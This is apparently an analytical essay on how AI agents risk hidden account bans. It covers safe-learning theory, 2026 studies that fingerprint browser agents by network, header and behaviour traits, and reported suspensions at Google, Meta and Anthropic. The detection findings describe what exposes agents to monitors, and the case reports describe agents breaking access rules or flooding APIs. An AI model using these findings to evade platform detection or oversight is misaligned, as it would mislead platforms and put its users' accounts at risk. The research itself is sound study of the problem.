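Of the three bodies of theory here, this one fits a ban best because it never assumes a second chance. But its planner always knows how many people are infected and is uncertain only about the threshold. The shop's agent doesn't know its risk score either, and its pace is a poor substitute because the score can keep rising for weeks while the pace stays constant. The planner's threshold is also fixed, so a level that has been safe for long enough remains safe, whereas a platform that retrains its models can move the threshold below a pace it used to allow.

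The table also depends on the assumption about delays. If the platform issues all its bans on the 1st of each month and the agent speeds up on the 2nd, the chance of a pending ban is still 30 per cent after twenty quiet days, because no ban could have arrived in that time.

### Asking someone who knows better

An agent might avoid experiments by asking a person before it does anything risky. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines when this works. In each round, the agent either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do in that situation. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these chances is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent tries to keep this overall chance close to the mentor's, and it must ask for help less and less often over time.

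Their first result is that, in the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor for help at a falling rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided it. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help in the next. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most sections. If it guesses wrong 5,000 times and each mistake has a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, its chance of survival is 0.999^5,000, or less than 1 per cent.

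The positive result requires more structure. The mentor's behaviour has to follow a pattern simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The mentor's advice also has to carry over between similar situations, a condition the paper calls local generalization. If x is the current situation and x′ an earlier one, then using the advice from x′ in x may change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

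L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm when the situation resembles one it has asked about, and otherwise asks. Both its extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking then approach zero over time.

This result is promising for accounts because the agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never observes how risky its actions were, so the platform could keep the score hidden. But the agent may need to ask many questions. If one number describes each situation, the paper's limit on questions over T rounds grows like T^(5/6), or 100,000 questions in a million rounds. With ten numbers, it grows like T^(41/42), or about 720,000 questions. These figures leave out the constants and other factors in the real limits, so they only show how quickly the limit grows as situations become more complicated.

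The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application altogether. The shop's owner is a safe mentor for the work she used to do. An agent that copied her habit of making five changes a day would probably keep the account open, but it would do little more than she did. If the agent asks her whether it may make a twentieth change today, she can't answer, because only people who work for the platform know where the threshold is.

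The hidden score also makes it hard for the agent to recognise similar situations. A twentieth change can look the same in today's log whether it follows a quiet month or a busy one. If the owner approved it after a quiet month, the agent might conclude that it needn't ask after a busy one. To avoid this, the agent's description of the situation would have to include the account's history, and perhaps information that only the platform has.

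Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must earn high rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. They explain the need for help with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. With a mentor, the agent can eventually perform almost as well as the mentor while asking ever more rarely, and without ever being reset. However, this agent observes the state of the world at every step, which a real agent can't do if the state includes the hidden risk score.

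### Penalties for side effects

Another approach is to make the agent avoid damage that its instructions don't mention. Two early proposals penalise an agent for reducing what it, or someone in its position, could do later. Both compare the result of an action with the result of doing nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). The reachability of a state y from a state x is

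R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γ^N

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ is a number slightly below 1. A state that the agent can reach quickly has a reachability near 1, and one that it can never reach has 0. In its basic form, the penalty for ending up in state x is

average over all states y of max(R(x₀; y) − R(x; y), 0)

where x₀ is the state that would have resulted from inaction. The agent pays only for states that have become harder to reach.

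Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation soon afterwards. It uses a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent isn't asked to pursue but should remain able to pursue. In its basic form, the penalty for action a in state x is

sum over goals i of |Qᵢ(x, a) − Qᵢ(x, nothing)|

where Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect under goal i if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent subtracts a multiple of this penalty from its ordinary reward.

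Either method could in principle protect an account, but only if the agent's model includes the score. Suppose the owner plans a spring sale in ten days, and copying one more ad would bring a ban in seven. With γ = 0.99 and one step per day, the sale's reachability is 0.99^10, or about 0.90, if the agent does nothing, and 0 if it copies the ad. An agent whose model includes the score would detect this loss. An agent whose model includes only ads and budgets would calculate 0.90 in both cases, so the penalty would be zero. Looking further ahead wouldn't help, because its model never predicts a ban.

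The agent doesn't need to know the exact score. As γ approaches 1, reachability becomes the highest achievable probability of ever reaching a state. If the agent is unsure of the threshold but estimates that one more change adds 0.25 percentage points to the chance of a permanent ban, the chance of reaching any state that needs the account falls by the same amount. If an auxiliary goal is to keep the ads running for the next 30 days, and a ban would eliminate all 30, the attainable utility penalty is 30 × 0.0025, or 0.075 days of ads. Over a month, these small penalties can add up to enough to deter the agent.

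The comparison with inaction can also hide harm. If a ban is already certain, doing nothing won't save the account, so further copying doesn't affect the spring sale and isn't penalized for it. An agent that knew the exact threshold would have a similar problem earlier, because no single action in the invented account decided whether the ban came. Comparing the whole month's work with a month of inaction would reveal the harm in both cases, if the agent made the comparison before starting.

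An evaluation could test whether a language-model agent has a useful model of account standing by giving it a simulated shop with a hidden score and a delayed ban. It could spread the work over several sessions and record whether the agent slows down, asks the owner or mentions the risk before the ban. It would also have to measure how much work the agent completes, since an agent that does nothing would never be banned. A test in which every harmful action has a visible effect within the same session would not measure this ability.

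### Learning from other people's bans

One shop can't learn much from a single ban, but a company that operates agents for thousands of shops might learn from the bans across all of them. Those shops would again provide the repeated trials that the bandit methods need. The company would also know which account each ban belonged to, and could compare whole ways of working instead of searching for a single action that led to the ban.

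Suppose the company randomly assigns 5,000 willing customers to a pace of 10 changes a day and another 5,000 to a pace of 20. After three months, the platform has banned 50 accounts (1 per cent) in the slower group and 150 (3 per cent) in the faster one. Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap, so the company would have good evidence that the faster pace was riskier for its customers, even without knowing the score or the threshold. But about 100 extra customers would have lost their accounts, which is a serious objection to running the experiment.

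Without random assignment, the comparison may be badly wrong. The platform might ban 4 per cent of new accounts and 1 per cent of old ones, whatever their pace. If 80 per cent of the fast group and 20 per cent of the slow group are new, the ban rates are 3.4 and 1.6 per cent. Speed then appears to double the risk, although it has no effect. The company could correct for the age of an account, but not for traits it can't see, such as the record of the network on which the owner registered.

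Missing reports can also distort the figures. A customer who loses an account may cancel the service without saying why, while an angry customer may be more likely to report a ban than a satisfied one is to report that nothing happened. If the platform's notices are vague, bans for unrelated reasons, such as a forbidden product, will end up in the same data. Because enforcement comes late, the most recent accounts will look safer than they are until enough time has passed.

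The accounts may not be independent trials either, because the platform could link those that share the company's IP addresses and ban many at once. The data would then reflect how the platform treats this company's software, which might be of little use to a shop with a different agent. Limits can differ even within one platform. In the Instagram experiment, the threshold depended on the network the traffic came from.

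Correcting for these problems requires more detail about each customer, which makes privacy harder to protect. A record of an account's pace and whether it survived reveals little. Adding the account's age, devices, network, linked accounts and customer complaints would improve the comparison but expose much more about the business and the people who deal with it. The company could publish only totals or group accounts into broad categories, but this would hide some of the differences that matter to the platform.

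The most realistic use of pooled data is probably to give an agent a better starting belief. A pottery shop's agent could start with the ban rates of similar shops operating at different paces, then update its belief with Liski and Salanié's method as weeks pass without a penalty. It still wouldn't know this account's score, which might have been high before the agent arrived. The company would also have to keep collecting data, because the old ban rates could become misleading each time the platform retrained its models.

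## How platforms recognise AI agents

Pooled ban data can mislead if a platform treats one company's agents differently from another's. The platform would first have to recognise that an agent is operating an account, and perhaps which agent it is. Four studies from 2026 tested how well a website could do this. The researchers built their own detectors, so the results show what a platform could detect but not what Meta or any other platform looks for.

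Older bots often give themselves away. A simple scraper downloads a page's text without running its scripts, whereas an ordinary browser runs them. AI agents usually operate a real browser, so they pass this check. A site can still look for smaller differences. Researchers use the word *fingerprint* for a set of traits by which a site can recognise a visitor or a type of software. The traits come from four layers:

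| Layer | What a site can record | When |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The IP address, and the encryption settings that the browser proposes | Before the site sends the page |
| Request | Headers that come with each request, such as the browser's name and preferred language | With every request |
| Browser | Screen size, fonts, time zone, number of processor cores | Once a script on the page runs |
| Behaviour | Typing, scrolling, mouse movement and their timing | While the visitor uses the page |

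### Where the agent runs

The network layer mostly reveals which computer and browser a visitor is using, so it matters whether an agent runs on the user's own computer or on a company's servers. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) compared the two setups in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*. In January and February 2026, they sent six AI agents, along with older scrapers and browser-automation tools, to a set of test websites. They also visited the sites in person from two Linux computers to show what a human visit looks like. Their data set covers 1,383 visits and leaves out typing, scrolling and mouse movement.

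They then trained a classifier to work out which tool, or whether a person, was behind each visit. Its accuracy depended heavily on which traits it could use:

| Traits used | Visits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| IP address and network provider | 60% |
| Encryption settings | 45% |
| Both of these | 81% |
| Browser traits and request headers | 93% |
| All of the above | 99% |

Agents that ran on the researchers' own computers used those computers' IP address and often had the same encryption settings as their ordinary browsers, so the classifier frequently confused these tools when it relied only on network traits. Hosted agents were easier to recognise. For example, data centres owned 88 per cent of the IP addresses that ChatGPT Agent used, but none of those the local agents used.

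If the pottery shop's owner uses a hosted agent, Meta could therefore see her account being used from an unfamiliar computer in a data centre. If the agent runs as an extension in her own browser, her network traits would look much the same as before.

Request headers can show that a visitor is a program even when its network traits look ordinary. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, ran six agents 30 times each on a test site and compared them with 30 people and three older crawlers. Almost all requests from four of the agents lacked the header that states the visitor's preferred language. In 89 per cent of requests from Browser Use, an open-source agent, the headers contradicted one another, which would not happen with a real browser. Some of these differences may arise because several of the agents used a "headless" browser, which has no visible window. An agent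 working in the owner's visible browser might not show them.

Data from the network and request layers was not always enough to distinguish one agent from another. The agents built on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had nearly identical traits in both layers, and a classifier that used either layer alone never correctly identified Gemini.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, found browser traits much less useful for recognising AI agents than Fayolle and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues built a test website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying in a forum. Seven agents each completed 1,000 runs, and 56 students completed 546 in total. The agents were OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern.

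The researchers trained a classifier, also called FP-Agent, to sort the runs into eight groups, one for each agent and one for people. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of runs assigned to a group that belong there) with recall (the share of a group's runs that the classifier finds). The classifier scored 0.82 using browser traits alone.

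Most of the classifier's mistakes involved Atlas, Browser Use and Claude, which had identical browser fingerprints when they ran on the same computer. It made fewer mistakes with the students, who used their own computers and whose fingerprints never matched an agent's. But Wang and colleagues warn that a person's fingerprint could match an agent's in practice. This seems especially likely when an agent works in its user's own browser, because they then share the same screen, fonts and time zone.

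The two studies probably differ partly because they recorded different traits. Fayolle and colleagues included request headers and the browser's permissions, such as whether a site may send notifications. Browser Use reported most permissions as denied, while Claude looked more like a human visitor. (Settings meant to hide automation often made agents easier to recognise, because they produced combinations of traits that are rare in real browsers.)

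### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

The FP-Agent classifier's F1 score rose from 0.82 with browser traits to 0.999 with behaviour. With both, the score reached 1.000, meaning the classifier made no mistakes in the test. The students and the agents did the same tasks in visibly different ways.

Mouse movement was one of the clearest signs of an agent. When a person moves the pointer across a page, the browser reports a continuous stream of positions. For all seven agents, it reported a single movement at the point of the click, as if the pointer had jumped there.

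The agents also typed differently from the students and from one another. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text into fields. Claude normally filled a field in one step without pressing any keys. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys less than 10 milliseconds apart on average. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed the next key before releasing the previous one.

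All the agents scrolled in separate jumps. Some went straight to the button or field they needed, probably because they could read the page's underlying code. Others moved down in stages, which is consistent with looking at a new screenshot after each scroll. The students generally scrolled for longer and varied more, although ChatGPT Agent's scrolls were even longer on average.

A detector needs only a short part of a session to pick up these habits. When Wang and colleagues limited how much of each session the classifier received, its performance levelled off after about one minute with both kinds of traits, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone.

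Kang and colleagues also used behaviour to tell all their agents and human participants apart without error, including the three agents with nearly identical network traits. They designed some pages on their site to draw out differences in behaviour. On one page, a button appeared only when the visitor moved the pointer over a panel, and only two of the six agents clicked it.

These behaviours may change when an agent's software is updated. ChatGPT's agent pasted its text in Wang and colleagues' study but entered it one character at a time in Kang and colleagues' study, which used a different version.

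The agent's log may not record these habits. When the pottery shop's agent enters an ad title, it might log "typed 'blue mug'", while the platform might record a paste, no key presses and a pointer that jumped across the screen.

### Which model is behind the agent

A site that knows it is dealing with an agent may be able to tell which language model controls it. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues tested this in *Known By Their Actions* (2026) with 14 models that looked up information on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. All the models used the same harness, the software that shows a model the page and carries out its actions. The researchers placed their own tracker in the browser, so the study does not show that Wikipedia or Amazon collects this information.

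The researchers calculated 41 traits from each session, including how long the agent waited before its first action, where it clicked and how far it scrolled. Their main classifier's highest F1 score for any single model was 0.97. Its average score across all 14 models ranged from 0.73 to 0.79 on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing. A classifier that saw only the first 10 events in a session averaged 0.27. After 100 events it reached 0.72, almost as high as with the full session.

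Timing was the most useful kind of trait for telling models apart. Some models paused for longer than others, or their pauses varied more. A model's ability did not predict how easy it was to identify. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the most questions correctly in one set of tasks but was harder to identify than most of the others, and the least accurate model was one of the easiest to identify.

Lugoloobi and colleagues mainly worry that a malicious site could recognise a model and then use an attack known to work on it. They also expect some sites to refuse particular models for legal, commercial or cost reasons. If a platform did this, the pottery shop's owner could lose access after her agent's developer switched models, even though her instructions and ads hadn't changed. The researchers give no evidence that any platform refuses particular models.

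### How the results hold up outside the laboratory

The near-perfect scores come from tests in which the classifier had already seen the same agents doing the same tasks. Changing the conditions often lowered the scores sharply:

| What changed | F1 score before | F1 score after |
|---|---|---|
| FP-Agent met a new task, using behaviour alone | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| FP-Agent met a new task, using behaviour and browser traits | 1.000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
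| The model classifier met a new website | 0.71 to 0.81 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| The model classifier met a new harness | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.10 to 0.21 |

The last row comes from a smaller test with six models, where random guessing would score about 0.17. The classifier scored close to that after the harness changed, so it had learned almost nothing useful about the models themselves. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained it on both harnesses, its scores recovered to between 0.74 and 0.81.

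A large platform would have less trouble with new tasks and websites than these tests suggest, because it only needs to recognise agents on its own pages and could run popular agents there to collect examples, much as the researchers did. New agents would still be a problem, because FP-Agent labels each visitor as either a person or one of seven agents and has no category for any others. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions of the same agents, but they expect its performance to decline as agents change.

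It is harder to tell how often these detectors would mistake a person for an agent. FP-Agent's perfect score is based on about 109 human runs, a fifth of the 546. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human runs would have about a one in three chance of classifying 109 independent runs without a mistake. The evidence is weaker still because each student did several runs, so the runs were not independent.

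On a busy site, a detector with an error rate of 1 per cent would flag many human sessions. If agents carried out 1,000 of a site's 100,000 sessions and the detector caught them all, it would also flag 990 of the 99,000 human sessions. Almost half of the flagged sessions would therefore belong to people.

The human participants in the FP-Agent study were also a narrow group, all of them undergraduates. A person who uses a password manager, dictation software or only the keyboard may, like an agent, fill in fields without pressing keys or click without moving a mouse. A detector trained on students might mistake some of these people for agents. In Kang and colleagues' study, all 30 people used the researchers' laptop, so a classifier could have partly learned to recognise the laptop. When the researchers removed the traits most closely tied to the computer and its connection, the classifier's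 score for recognising people from network traits fell from 0.97 to 0.84, but behaviour still separated everyone perfectly.

The studies also assigned each session to one kind of visitor, so their results don't show how a detector would classify a session shared by a person and an agent. The pottery shop's owner, for example, might write an ad herself, let the agent copy it and then correct the price by hand.

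Wang and colleagues also tested two free controls for AI bots from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7 per cent of sites used Cloudflare in May 2026. Wang and colleagues turned on both controls and sent all seven agents to their test site. FP-Agent had recognised all seven, but Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six finished their tasks.

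The comparison favours FP-Agent, because Wang and colleagues had trained it on these seven agents, while Cloudflare's free controls are aimed largely at crawlers and assistants that collect pages. Cloudflare lists Manus as a known bot, so it probably blocked Manus because Manus identifies itself. The test did not cover Cloudflare's paid products or any platform's private systems. It does show that an agent can finish a task on a protected site without being stopped. When that happens, the agent's principal can infer little about whether the site could have recognised the agent.

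### From a session to an account

The detectors in these studies classified one session at a time. An account score can combine many sessions, so even a mediocre detector may become accurate. Suppose a detector flags 60 per cent of agents' sessions and 5 per cent of people's. If the platform checks 20 sessions per account and selects accounts with at least six flags, it will catch 99.8 per cent of the agents and only about 0.03 per cent of the people.

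The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but for some people they won't be. If the detector misclassifies an owner's dictation software as an agent on Monday, it will probably do the same on Tuesday, and combining the sessions would make the platform more confident in the wrong result.

### Recognising an agent is different from judging it abusive

The seven agents in the FP-Agent study booked flights, shopped and replied in a forum on a site built for those tasks. The study's classifier recognised all seven even though they did only what the site's operators had asked, so it could not have been detecting harm. Wang and colleagues describe their aim as detection "regardless of intent".

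A fraudster who types every message by hand may have human typing and mouse movement. A detector that only looks for automation would miss him but flag the pottery shop's agent when it orders clay.

Fayolle and colleagues could recognise all the agents they tested, but the defences on their test sites did not stop all of them. They also note that an agent's visit can be legitimate, such as when it books a train ticket for someone, and that some sites may want to admit agents while keeping other bots out. Wang and colleagues suggest that a site could respond to an agent by blocking it, showing it a different version of the page or applying special limits. A site could also use detection to measure its traffic or to charge for access.

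A platform can recognise an agent without banning the account. In the 2017 Instagram experiment, the researchers left the automated accounts open. The difference between recognition and a ban matters less where a platform forbids all automation, because evidence that an agent is operating the account is also evidence of a violation.

None of the four studies measured an account score, so they can't show how much weight any platform gives to a jumping pointer or a data-centre address. A platform might ignore such traits, use them only at sign-up, or weigh them heavily, and it might not record mouse movement at all.

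A platform that trains its score on past cases could still come to treat automation as a sign of abuse, even if its rules allow agents. Suppose 2 per cent of accounts are abusive, and that 80 per cent of these show signs of automation, compared with 5 per cent of honest accounts. An account with those signs then has about a 25 per cent chance of being abusive:

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25

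If the share of honest people who use agents rises from 5 to 30 per cent, the chance that the pottery shop is abusive falls to about 5 per cent. The signs of an agent are just as easy to detect, but they are much weaker evidence of abuse. Until the platform retrains its model on newer accounts, the model will overestimate that chance almost fivefold.

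## Reported cases of accounts lost or suspended after agent use

In early 2026, people began reporting that they had lost accounts after connecting AI agents to them. The best-documented case is Google's, because the company confirmed that it had restricted a group of users and explained why. The most widely shared case, a permanent ban from advertising on Meta, rests on one person's Reddit post. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also suspended the account of the creator of a popular agent for a few hours.

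In the Google and Anthropic cases, users mostly lost access to the AI models that powered their agents. The Meta advertisers, like the pottery shop's owner, lost the accounts their agents were working in.

### Google and OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and does tasks such as managing email and browsing the web. It came out in November 2025, according to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules*. Some people connected it through OAuth to Antigravity, Google's AI coding product, which let their agents use Gemini models at a reduced price without going through Google's official developer channels.

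In February 2026, some of these users began getting 403 errors, which mean that a server refuses access. *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a post on the Google AI Forum, complains that Google gave no warning. It says a 429, the usual error for exceeding a rate limit, would have been acceptable. An agent can respond to a 429 by waiting, but these users had already lost access by the time they saw a 403.

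By 23 February, Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, had confirmed the restrictions in a statement on X, which VentureBeat quotes. He blamed "malicious usage" of Antigravity for degrading the service and said Google had needed a quick way to shut these users out. He acknowledged that some of them had not known about the rule and promised them a way to regain access. Business Today (2026) reported that Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, called the move "pretty draconian". He added that Anthropic contacted him politely about problems, whereas Google just banned people.

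On 27 February, Google announced that it was restoring access for everyone it had recently restricted for using third-party tools with Antigravity. *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw* (DeepakNess, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Google kept the rule against this use, and its FAQ recommends an API key for people who want to use another coding agent with Gemini.

Some users in *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, another forum thread, confirmed that they had regained access. In *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, one user complained that the problem was still there after a month and that support had never answered. New bans followed, including one reported on 21 March in a thread headed *WARNING*. The user said that Google's own Gemini model had suggested a forbidden tool the day before and walked them through the setup.

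How much Google shut off is harder to establish. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Mohan said users had lost only Antigravity and could still use Gmail, YouTube and Photos. He probably understated the loss, since several users also reported losing Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for its models. Google's notice about restoring access appeared on the Gemini CLI project's discussion page, which RyanShook (2026) linked to on 28 February in *Addressing Antigravity Bans and Reinstating Access*.

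The evidence that Google disabled whole accounts is weaker. One user posted a screenshot of an email from Google saying it had disabled their account for a policy violation, but PiunikaWeb notes that the email doesn't mention OpenClaw or give an exact reason. DeepakNess describes a person who lost their entire Google account after connecting Gmail to OpenClaw, without using Antigravity. Google may have disabled that account under a different rule, so Mohan's statement about the Antigravity restrictions could still be true.

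Another user in the $250 thread said that Google froze all their cloud projects, including backups, after they connected OpenClaw to the Gemini API for a test. These reports make it plausible that some people lost much more than a coding tool, but none shows that Google closed a whole account because its owner used OpenClaw with Antigravity.

### The Claude Code advertiser and other Meta reports

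The Reddit post about Meta has the title "Claude Code got my Meta ads account permanently banned". (Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.) Blend AI's *Will using MCP with my Meta Ads account get it suspended?* (2026) quotes the post and gives the author's username as SurfaceLabs. Blend AI sells a tool for connecting AI to ad accounts, and most of the other retellings also come from companies with something to sell. They give roughly this sequence:

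1. The advertiser gave Claude Code full access to the ad account. The agent pulled campaign data, generated ads and moved budgets, according to Whoff, in *Claude Code Got Someone's Meta Ads Account Banned*.
2. This worked for about a week.
3. Meta permanently banned the account. Bello (2026), in *Meta Ads MCP ban*, lists the campaigns, custom audiences and pixel history among the losses.
4. The advertiser's appeals failed, according to Whoff.

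All of this comes from the advertiser or from people retelling the advertiser's account, and the retellings don't give dates for the connection or the ban. Blend AI and Bello also quote a notice from Meta that they say recurs almost word for word in such cases. It objects to "an automation that doesn't follow our rules" but doesn't name a tool, a rule or an action.

SurfaceLabs believed that Claude Code had been "hammering the API too fast" and that its budget changes looked like a bot's. The advertiser also thought that publishing AI-generated ads without human review had broken Meta's policies. This is the closest thing to a first-hand explanation, but it is unclear from the passage whether the explanation came from Meta or was the advertiser's own guess.

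Vendors disagree about what caused the bans, and each vendor's explanation tends to favour its own product. Supermetrics, which connects to ad platforms through their official APIs, claims that nearly all the reported bans involved agents operating a browser. Blend AI, which sells a layer of approvals and rate limits between the agent and Meta's API, blames agents that called the API directly without such safeguards.

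The retellings also differ on what the agent would have seen. Blend AI says agents in these bans kept retrying after errors until Meta's systems flagged the pattern, while Whoff says everything worked for a week in the SurfaceLabs case. If Blend AI is right, the agent's log would have contained many errors, unlike the pottery shop's log, and a more careful agent might have stopped.

Jon Loomer's *AI-Related Ad Account Shutdowns, Meta AI Chat, and More* describes similar losses reported by other advertisers, including Naman Bansal, who claimed on LinkedIn to have lost 17 ad accounts. Loomer, who trains advertisers, understood that some people had recovered their accounts and others had not. He guessed that Meta had failed to allow for the large number of API calls that agents make. His *Meta Ads AI Connectors and Claude*, written the week after Meta announced an official connection for agents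 in late April, dates the reports to about two months earlier. He still hadn't heard what had happened to the accounts.

A vendor's decision to withdraw a feature is somewhat better evidence, since it cost the vendor money. Commslayer, which makes customer-service software, announced in *AI agent disabled on FB and IG comments* that its AI agent would no longer reply to comments on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had restricted a customer's account, and its notice gave "automations that mimic human activity" as an example of what it forbids. Commslayer's cofounder admitted, "We can't prove it was us," and said he didn't expect switching to another company's tool to help.

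### Anthropic's suspensions

In April 2026, Anthropic suspended Steinberger's Claude account, citing suspicious activity. Drecksler (2026), in *Anthropic briefly suspended OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger’s account for suspicious activity*, reports that Steinberger posted about it on X and an Anthropic engineer publicly offered to help. Anthropic restored the account within hours.

Steinberger said he used Claude only to test whether OpenClaw still worked with it. Anthropic had recently stopped covering OpenClaw under Claude subscriptions, so OpenClaw users had to pay separately through the API. His tests might have broken that rule or just looked unusual, and "suspicious activity" could describe either. He also had a large audience and worked for OpenAI, an Anthropic competitor, so the quick response doesn't show how an ordinary user would fare.

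Ordinary users had reported bans two months earlier. A PiunikaWeb article of 19 February (2026) collects complaints from subscribers to Claude Max, Anthropic's $200-a-month plan. One said that Anthropic had banned them just after they renewed for a year, and that they had only built a usage tracker with Claude Code. Someone on X thought the company was targeting people with several paid accounts.

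In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, Hugo Daniel reports that he was using Claude Code when he got the error "This organization has been disabled." The title attributes the ban to a file of instructions for the agent, but the error doesn't mention any file or action. The agent's last action may have had nothing to do with the ban.

### Sorting the cases by cause

An agent can endanger an account by breaking an access rule, such as one about which software may use a login, by doing too much in a short time, or by slowly raising a risk score through many actions that are harmless on their own. Only the slow build-up fits the full pattern of a hidden score and a late penalty.

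Google seems to have banned users mainly for breaking an access rule. A reply in *Explanation regarding the suspension of my account* quotes terms that forbid using third-party software to reach the service and give OpenClaw as an example. One user in the $250 thread lost access after connecting OpenClaw "just to try it out", without using it heavily. Another forum user reported a ban over OpenCode and had never tried OpenClaw. Google wouldn't have needed a risk score for either ban, because connecting the tool was itself a violation.

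Users disagreed about whether Google had made the rule clear. One said Google had presented the terms at setup, and another objected that a clause about OpenClaw couldn't have existed when they registered. The mention of OpenClaw must have been fairly new, since OpenClaw had been out for only a few months, but the general ban on third-party software could have been older.

Enforcement was probably somewhat delayed as well. A user in *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity* found out about the rule and fixed the offending setting the evening before the block, but lost access anyway. Users could still identify the cause fairly easily, because many lost access around the same time and could compare their experiences. *Explanation regarding the suspension of my account* describes finding the cause by searching community discussions.

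A burst of activity is the most likely explanation for a smaller case in Whoff's article. He writes that Twitter suspended his agent's account because the agent posted too fast, though the same article claims that the agent has never got a platform account banned. In *Anyone got banned by Facebook for using n8n?*, a user of n8n, a workflow automation tool, reported losing a Facebook account and a page after about ten posts in four or five days, some only minutes apart. The account was also new, which may have mattered more than the pace, and the user doesn't mention an AI agent.

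A burst of replies is unlikely to have caused the Commslayer customer's restriction. The company says that its agent replied to fewer than 40 per cent of comments, waited a random time of up to 20 minutes before each reply, and kept to a tight hourly limit. If the agent did cause the restriction, Meta probably objected to the automation itself or to a pattern that built up over time. The wording of the notice suggests that the restriction was for breaking a rule.

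The SurfaceLabs ban is the best candidate for a slow build-up, but the evidence fits other causes too:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A broken rule | The notice quoted in similar cases refers to automation that breaks Meta's rules | It doesn't name the rule, and Meta allows some automation |
| A burst of activity | The advertiser thought the agent had called the API too fast | The account reportedly lasted about a week |
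| A slow build-up | The ban came after about a week of work | A late penalty for one act, or a burst on the last day, would look the same |

Supermetrics infers from the quiet week that Meta's systems add up risk signals until the account crosses a threshold. This is plausible, given how other platforms score accounts, but Supermetrics doesn't cite Meta for it. If the timestamps in a request log were evenly spread over the week, a burst of requests would be an unlikely cause. To confirm Supermetrics's explanation, Meta would still have to reveal when it first flagged the account and what the score was, if it used one.

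For Steinberger and Daniel, there is too little information to choose a cause.

### Why the reports give no rate of bans

These reports can't show what share of agent users lose their accounts, because the number of bans and the number of users are both unknown.

A count of reports would include some bans more than once and miss others because the account holder never posted about them. Blend AI places the SurfaceLabs post in a Reddit forum about Facebook ads, while Bello places it in one about Claude, so a search of both forums might find the same ban twice. In the podcast episode *Beware of connecting your ad account with AI*, Covitz warns of advertisers losing "10, 15, even 17 ad accounts". The 17 are probably Bansal's. Covitz also presents as fact Loomer's guess that too many API calls led to the shutdowns.

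Some bans that follow agent use have nothing to do with the agent. Meta also bans or restricts people who report no agent use, and who might well have blamed an agent if they had connected one that week. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta wrongly banned her for fraud and deception, and an automated system rejected her appeal. Mojo Dojo's *Meta Deployed AI and It Is Killing Our Agency* reports that Meta repeatedly banned new employees' work accounts within ten hours after they uploaded identity documents. In Jon Loomer's *Meta Restricted My Account for Sharing a Link to Meta’s Documentation*, a comment of a kind he had posted hundreds of times seems to have triggered the restriction.

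Coincidence alone could produce many Reddit posts about accounts banned soon after their owners connected an agent. Suppose 100,000 advertisers each connect an agent to one account, and Meta bans 0.1 per cent of accounts a month for unrelated reasons. Even if agents added no risk, about 100 of these advertisers would lose their accounts within a month of connecting the agent, including about 23 within the first week.

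Uneventful use attracts much less attention. Technically's *I Let Claude Code Autonomously Run Ads for a Month* (2026) describes giving an agent $1,500 and full control of a Meta ads account in January 2026. Most people whose agents work for a month without trouble have no reason to write about it. Platforms that can recognise agents reliably could compare ban rates for accounts with and without them, after correcting for differences such as account age.

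Vendors' safety figures don't show how often agent use leads to account loss. GoMarble's *Will connecting AI tools to Meta ads get you banned in 2026?* (2026) claims zero "Meta-confirmed account bans" attributable to its agent. It gives the number of users as both more than 10,000 and more than 12,000, and leaves the date and the number of tool calls blank. More importantly, Meta's notices in these cases don't name the tool, so GoMarble's count of confirmed bans could stay at zero even if some of its customers had lost their accounts because of its agent.

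## Signed requests and official channels for agents

Google restricted people for using its login with software it hadn't approved, and the notices that vendors attribute to Meta mention only automation that breaks its rules. An agent might avoid both problems by identifying itself openly through a channel the platform has approved. It could sign each request to show whose software sent it, or use a connection that the platform built for agents. Either method makes some causes of account loss less likely, but protects the account much less than it may appear to.

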